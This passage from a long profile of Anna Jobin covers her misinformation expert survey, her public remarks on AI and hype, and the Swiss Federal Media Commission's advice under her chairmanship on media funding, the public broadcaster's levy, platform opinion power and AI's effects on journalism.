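The experts thus rated measures aimed at platforms and the press slightly above those meant to make individuals harder to fool. The differences are small for a sample of 26 people, and the article stresses that the ratings barely vary. Media literacy was rated lower than one might expect from the Swiss Academies' *How to counter online misinformation and conspiracy theories*, an earlier release on the same survey, which listed a lack of it among the most important challenges. The two results are compatible if the experts saw a serious problem but doubted that courses would fix it. Research cited in the article finds that the effects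 of literacy training are small and often short-lived.

Most wanted better regulation of platforms, but some, especially scholars in countries such as Brazil where populist parties threatened democracy, warned that governments could use regulatory powers for propaganda. Twenty-two of the 47 expected the situation to get worse, 20 expected no change and five expected it to improve.

The survey has two large gaps. The team could not recruit any politicians, lawyers or technology company representatives, who would write the regulation or have to comply with it. The last round took place in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the ranking reflects expert opinion just before cheap machine-written text became widely available. The experts worried about deepfakes but, as the team acknowledges, did not foresee the rise of generative AI.

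Jobin can now bring such research to officials more directly, as co-lead of the disinformation group of the Swiss National Science Advice Network, which research institutions and the federal government launched on 29 September 2025. The network's *A national science advice network to anticipate crises and support the authorities* (2025) cites the Covid-19 pandemic as proof that scientists and politicians need to work together before a crisis starts. Federal and cantonal authorities can ask the network for advice in normal times as well as in emergencies.

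### Hype, regulation and risk

Jobin's recent public remarks on generative AI mostly concern everyday use. In June 2026 she told the French-language edition of the news site Watson that AI answers can sound plausible and still be wrong, and that people should check them against other sources. The Human-IST Institute's *Anna Jobin explains AI hallucinations in an interview with Watson* (2026) adds that she discussed the responsibility of AI companies to make their models safer. Two years earlier, she argued in the newspaper *La Liberté* that AI output should not be compared to human artistic creation.

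In May 2025, Jobin responded on the social network Bluesky to an article about the coming "AI university" by writing that "most humans learn best from other humans". She also reposted her statement about an experiment in which University of Zurich researchers had posted AI-written comments on Reddit without telling readers. Jobin, who had helped write the Association of Internet Researchers' ethics guidelines, said that digital spaces deserve the same ethical protection as offline ones.

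The same month, after the newspaper *20 Minuten* interviewed her about rules for social media, readers objected that users, not the state, should decide. Jobin replied on Bluesky that she had been asking for more rights for users. Such rights usually require a law, so the readers had a point about the state's involvement, although they had missed her argument for users' rights.

Jobin was already speaking about hype in June 2021, when she addressed members of the Swiss parliament over dinner on "technology, hype and ethics". In March 2023, when an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, three German outlets ran pieces that HIIG lists among her media appearances. One headline described the letter's supporters or readers as "victims of the hype", and another was about what was needed instead of a moratorium. That June, the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* featured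 her in an article on what happens if AI gets out of control. Editors usually write headlines, so these show which debates journalists associated her with, but not what she thought of a pause.

Jobin has no known public position on whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, or on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Her remark about providers' responsibility comes closest, but she made it in an interview about false answers. One cannot infer a position from her research either. Someone who thinks that people and institutions shape AI could consider a catastrophe unlikely because they can change course, or likely because companies and governments are competing too hard to do so.

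## What did the Swiss Federal Media Commission advise while Jobin chaired it?

The Federal Media Commission, known as EMEK in German and FMEC in English, advises the Federal Council, Switzerland's seven-member national government, on media questions. The government set it up in November 2012, when the media were changing fast and decisions about them were getting harder. The government appoints the president and other members, up to 15 people in all, from outside the administration. The commission may choose its own subjects, and the government can't dictate its conclusions. Its advice isn't binding, and it has no power to make rules or hand out money.

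Many of the commission's members work in the industry they advise on. According to EMEK's *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026), the members in 2025 included one manager each from the public broadcaster SRG SSR and the newspaper group Tamedia, the head of AlgorithmWatch's Swiss branch, and Manuel Puppis, a professor of media policy and one of two vice-presidents. Working groups draft the papers and the whole commission adopts them, so each paper reflects what people with competing interests could agree on. Jobin represented the commission in public, but its papers are weak evidence of her own views.

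The Federal Council appointed Jobin president on 11 June 2021, as the Federal Office of Communications (OFCOM) announced in *New Chair appointed to Federal Media Commission* (2021). She was already an ordinary member, and took over in October from Otfried Jarren, who left at the end of September. She introduced a fixed format for meetings, with a discussion with OFCOM, a talk by one member and, where possible, a visit from local media.

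Her presidency ended in 2026. The commission's annual report of 13 March 2026 lists her as president at the end of 2025, but does not give a date or reason for her departure or name a successor.

### Public money for private media

Voters rejected a package of extra aid for the media on 13 February 2022, four months after Jobin took over. OFCOM then asked the commission how Switzerland should support journalism in the longer run.

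EMEK's *Zukunft der Schweizer Medienförderung* (2023) starts from the view that direct democracy needs journalism and that the market no longer pays for enough of it. Advertising has moved to classified sites and online platforms, and few people pay for news online. Publishers have responded by sharing articles from a few central newsrooms, so papers in different towns carry the same national and foreign coverage. The commission concluded that variety had fallen first and that newsrooms were now losing the capacity to produce journalism.

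Existing aid depends on the medium. The state subsidises postal delivery of printed newspapers and gives some local radio and regional television stations a share of the broadcasting levy that households and companies pay. A news site that publishes only online gets neither, even if it covers the same council meetings. A publisher whose readers switch from paper to phones loses the postal subsidy while it is paying to move online.

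The commission wanted to replace both schemes with a single one that covers every medium. Any private outlet could apply if it addressed the general public and accepted the industry's own code of conduct. Some of the money would go to services that all outlets share, such as training, the Press Council and a national news agency. The rest would support start-ups, new projects and the running costs of newsrooms, especially regional ones.

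Running costs are the delicate part, because whoever pays a newsroom can put pressure on it. The commission described two ways to limit this. Outlets could promise certain services in return for the money, as local radio stations do now. Or any outlet that met published conditions could get the money automatically, which would leave officials almost nothing to decide. The commission based the automatic model on comparisons of European countries that Puppis had co-written, and gave examples of possible conditions:

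| What the condition concerns | Examples |
|---|---|
| Production | a newsroom in the region, a minimum investment in staff |
| Content | weekly updates, a minimum share of the outlet's own articles |
| Use | a minimum reach in the area served |
| Likely effect | how long and how regularly people use the service |

Automatic rules protect independence, but an office that may not judge quality has to rely on what it can count. If it counts articles, an outlet can meet the quota with thin ones. A minimum reach would also disadvantage new and small outlets, which the commission wanted to favour by paying a larger share of their costs. Under either model, the commission wanted a foundation or another body outside politics to distribute the money. It left the amount to politicians, and according to EMEK's *Jahresbericht 2022* (2023) it did not expect the new system before the mid-2030s.

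EMEK's *Jahresbericht 2023* (2024) acknowledges that press discussion of the proposal was wide and sometimes contentious. In March 2023, the commission published questions and answers on points that, judging by the coverage, it had worded unclearly.

Jobin defended the proposal in the press release that EMEK (2023) issued with the paper. She said the economic difficulties of regional and local media made it necessary to fund private journalism as well as SRG. She added that the change could not happen overnight and that outlets already receiving aid would need transitional help.

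She returned to the subject in August 2024, the week Tamedia announced it would cut almost 300 jobs at its newsrooms and printing plants. The Swiss Times' *President of the Media Commission calls for a response to the industry* (2024) reports that Jobin, speaking at Swiss Radio Day in Zurich, wanted the discussion about direct media funding to continue. "We don't want media deserts," she said, and called the private media indispensable. Direct funding is the politically difficult kind because the state pays outlets directly instead of lowering their postage or taxes.

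### One page on artificial intelligence

The commission turned to AI in the second half of 2023, and adopted a one-page paper that November. A version marked as an internal draft, EMEK's *5 Effekte des KI-Booms auf die Medien*, sets out five expected effects, most with an opportunity and a danger:

- **More imitations of journalism.** Anyone can now produce correct text and suitable pictures cheaply. This could bring new voices, or disinformation that looks like a newspaper.
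- **Automation in newsrooms.** Software could reduce errors and help with data. Editors might also overlook its mistakes, and experienced journalists might leave.
- **Changes in trust.** Readers might value known titles more, or stop believing anything.
- **More influence for technology companies.** Publishers could find new partners and become dependent on them.
- **AI rules that ignore the press.** The commission saw no opportunity here. It feared that the law would no longer securely protect journalists' sources. Separately, it warned that strict AI rules, for example on transparency, could conflict with freedom of expression or of the press.

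These forecasts lack evidence, and several allow for opposite outcomes, so they would be hard to disprove. The fifth is more definite. The commission later asked Natali Helberger, a law professor in Amsterdam, to examine the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI. She found that the AI Act doesn't class the use of AI in media as high-risk, and exempts synthetic content from its transparency duties if an editor has checked it. So the EU had not ignored the press, and the commission was later concerned that the rules required too little.

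### The public broadcaster's conflict of aims

In 2023 the commission also began to prepare for a popular initiative called "200 francs is enough". Households then paid a levy of 335 francs a year, most of it for SRG. The initiative would have cut the household levy to 200 francs and abolished the levy on companies. The Federal Council opposed it, but offered to lower the household levy to 300 francs and exempt more companies.

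In *Der mediale Service public im digitalen Zeitalter* (2024), EMEK rejected both plans. It expected them to weaken public service media, which have a public mandate to inform and serve the whole population, and to harm regional coverage most. It thought politicians should decide what they wanted from such media before arguing about the price.

When she presented the paper, Jobin said that public service media were in an "irresolvable conflict of objectives", according to The Swiss Times' *Independent experts want to reorganize the public media service* (2024). If a canton votes on a new hospital, for example, SRG has to inform everyone there. Many of them no longer watch scheduled television, so SRG needs articles and short videos that people can open on a phone. But a local publisher is trying to sell subscriptions to much the same coverage, and the law obliges SRG to show consideration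 for private media. The publisher may lose customers if SRG publishes a full report for free, but if SRG holds back, it fails people who have already paid the levy.

A second conflict concerns money. Parliament expects SRG to run efficiently, which favours central newsrooms, and to earn part of its income from advertising, which favours large audiences. But SRG's mandate also covers small languages and remote valleys.

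The commission proposed a way out for the period from 2035, after the current broadcasting licences expire:

1. The law would define public service media by what they provide, whatever the technology and whichever organisation does the work. They would be infrastructure, like energy or education, which the state secures even where it doesn't pay.
2. Their content would differ clearly from commercial offers and concentrate on politics, business, culture, education and science. Politicians would have to decide whether sports events that commercial stations also want, such as the Lauberhorn ski race, belong in it.
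3. They would give up advertising income in return for reliable public funding. Scheduled television could still carry adverts, so that the money didn't flow to foreign channels, but the proceeds would go into general support for the media.

For the public funding, the commission suggested linking the levy to inflation, replacing it with an income-based tax, or using part of VAT.

The third proposal would ease the second conflict, because a broadcaster that doesn't sell adverts has less reason to chase ratings. But the public contribution would have to rise by half to keep services as they are, since by the commission's figures the levy covers about two thirds of the cost and advertising about one third. The first conflict would remain, because a free report on the hospital vote competes with a paid one even if it is better and carries no adverts, and a requirement to be "clearly different"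 is hard to apply to news of the same event.

### How a feed becomes opinion power

A year later, the commission addressed online platforms, which neither SRG nor the private publishers can avoid. EMEK's *Plateformes* (2025), published on 14 January, describes how an ordinary business gives rise to what the commission called opinion power, the ability of a media company or online platform to influence what the public sees and thinks.

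A platform becomes more useful to each person as others join, and its growing audience attracts advertisers and publishers. People who leave lose their contacts and posts, so few do. A handful of companies therefore control the platforms where much of the public gets its news. In 2024, social media were the main source of news for a third of Swiss people aged 18 to 24.

Social networks and video services carry more posts than anyone could read, so their software ranks them, mainly by how likely each person is to react. It estimates this from what the person has liked, followed or lingered over. If a voter stops at a few angry clips about the hospital, the software shows more of them, and the voter no longer sees the local newspaper's explanation. The newspaper's editor notices and writes a sharper headline next time, and the campaigners do the same. The company has influenced the debate without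 taking a side, and the newspaper can't easily leave the platform because its readers are there.

Newspaper editors also select what people see, and some have commercial or political motives. But in the commission's view, journalistic ethics and a press council restrain editors, while platforms have no equivalent. Jobin's early research had found a small example of such unaccountable selection, in which Google's default language changed what Swiss people saw about their own country.

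The commission thought AI strengthens this power. A single written answer from a search engine gives readers less to compare than a list of links. The answer may be wrong, and if it names a newspaper as its source, the error can also damage that newspaper's reputation.

The commission also argued that platform owners can use ranking for political ends. It cited a *Washington Post* analysis which found that Republicans' posts on X were far more visible than Democrats' during the 2024 American presidential campaign. This doesn't establish that anyone programmed the difference, because the audience on X may have preferred Republican posts.

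The evidence on whether platforms polarise society is weaker still, and the commission wrote mostly about the effects they can have. This caution was justified, because companies give researchers little access to their data. In one study of Facebook, the algorithms changed while researchers were still collecting data.

The commission proposed five groups of measures and wanted the government to consider them together:

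- **Market power.** Switzerland could update its competition law and give dominant platforms duties in advance, instead of waiting for abuse. The EU already forbids the largest ones to favour their own services, and makes them let users take their data elsewhere.
- **Recommendation and moderation.** Platforms could have to offer a feed that doesn't rely on personal profiles, explain what their ranking takes into account, and publish assessments of the risks. The commission also wanted the government to consider limits on the use of personal data, and non-commercial alternatives.
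- **Public oversight.** Researchers and civil society would get access to data, and an independent authority would get enough money and expertise to enforce the rules.
- **AI.** Developers and users of AI systems would have duties of transparency and accountability. The commission favoured ratifying the Council of Europe's convention.
- **Media and digital skills.** Courses would cover how platforms earn money and rank content, and would reach people who have left school.

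The commission warned against treating the last of these as a substitute for regulation. The experts in Jobin's misinformation survey similarly rated rules for platforms above media literacy. Access to data looks like the most urgent measure. Without it, an authority would have to rely on the companies' accounts of the risks, and nobody could check whether a feed without profiling made a difference.

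### A public alternative to the platforms

Regulation can restrain commercial platforms without creating alternatives to them. Jobin said in February 2024 that Switzerland needed discussion forums that were not in American or Chinese hands. The commission developed this idea in *Vom «profit space» zum «public space»*, published on 28 May 2025, after commissioning a study from Leonhard Dobusch, a researcher at the University of Innsbruck.

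Dobusch argued that public service media should build transparent algorithms, open their sites to other people's content and host public debate. The commission applied these ideas to Switzerland. If someone watches football on a commercial video service, it will suggest more football. A public video service could also suggest a documentary from Ticino or an opposing view on the next vote, and explain why. It would still predict what the person likes, but also give weight to variety and chance discoveries. The commission cited experiments in which such systems led people to read more widely and tolerate opposing views better, while the systems remained no less useful.

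It also suggested that universities, museums, archives and private media could publish through the same infrastructure, and mentioned a shared video channel, a "Swiss YouTube". In its 2025 press release, *Medialer Service public als Infrastruktur*, EMEK asked politicians to examine these new tasks and define them clearly.

The main difficulty is attracting an audience. A public forum has to compete with platforms where people's friends already are, which is the network effect the commission had described four months earlier. Sharing content from many institutions might attract viewers, but it does less for debate, since people argue where others will answer. The proposals are also in tension with the 2024 paper. The commission now considered sharing advertising income with outside contributors, although it had recommended a year earlier that public service media give up such income altogether.

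### Journalism among other information

The last paper adopted under Jobin's presidency, in December 2025, examined what journalism has to compete with. It grew out of earlier work on whether journalism was losing relevance, for which researchers at the University of Neuchâtel had reviewed ten years of studies and found growing distrust of the media. The commission then held five round tables with journalists and trainers. According to EMEK's *Rapport annuel 2024* (2025), the participants worried about deepfakes and disinformation, but also saw trust in established media rise in uncertain times. Some found the researchers' remedies out of touch with practice.

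The December paper describes who now supplies information, what tasks they perform and what they want to achieve. A reader may find a reporter's article, a company's magazine and an influencer's video in the same feed. The commission found it increasingly difficult to compare such content by its motives, transparency, standards and verifiability. This matters for the commission's funding plan, because a state that wants to support journalism regardless of medium has to be able to say what counts as journalism.

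### What happened to the advice

In June 2024 the Federal Council went against the commission and decided to lower the household levy to 312 francs in 2027 and 300 francs in 2029. On 8 March 2026 voters rejected the "200 francs is enough" initiative, which would have cut SRG's funding further, so the Federal Council's smaller cut remained in place. The commission had opposed both cuts, but there is no evidence that its paper affected the vote.

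The commission's plan for funding private media remained a proposal, but the commission judged smaller bills against it. In February 2024 it accepted a plan to extend the subsidy for newspaper delivery, but only as a transitional measure, to be followed after seven years by support that does not depend on the medium. That September it asked parliament to open aid for broadcasters to all electronic media. In 2025 it opposed the government's proposed cuts to journalism training, indirect press aid and programmes in mountain regions.

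In January 2025, OFCOM gave the commission a list of questions about regional public service media, and it internally used the paper that the members adopted in March. In October, officials and the commission discussed SRG's next licence, which is due to start in 2029. Since these exchanges took place inside the administration, outsiders can't tell what they changed.

The government and the commission agreed that Switzerland needed a law on online platforms. The commission had supported one since 2022, and repeated its support when officials consulted it on a draft in September 2024. The government planned to focus on harmful content and users' rights, with some transparency rules modelled on the EU's. The commission called this an important first step but wanted more, as Swissinfo's *Experts recommend holistic strategy for online platforms* reported in January 2025. By December 2025 the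 draft law on communication platforms and search engines was out for public consultation, and the commission was discussing its reply. Such a law could let users challenge the deletion of a post, but addressing the market power that makes it hard for them to leave a platform would require separate changes to competition law.
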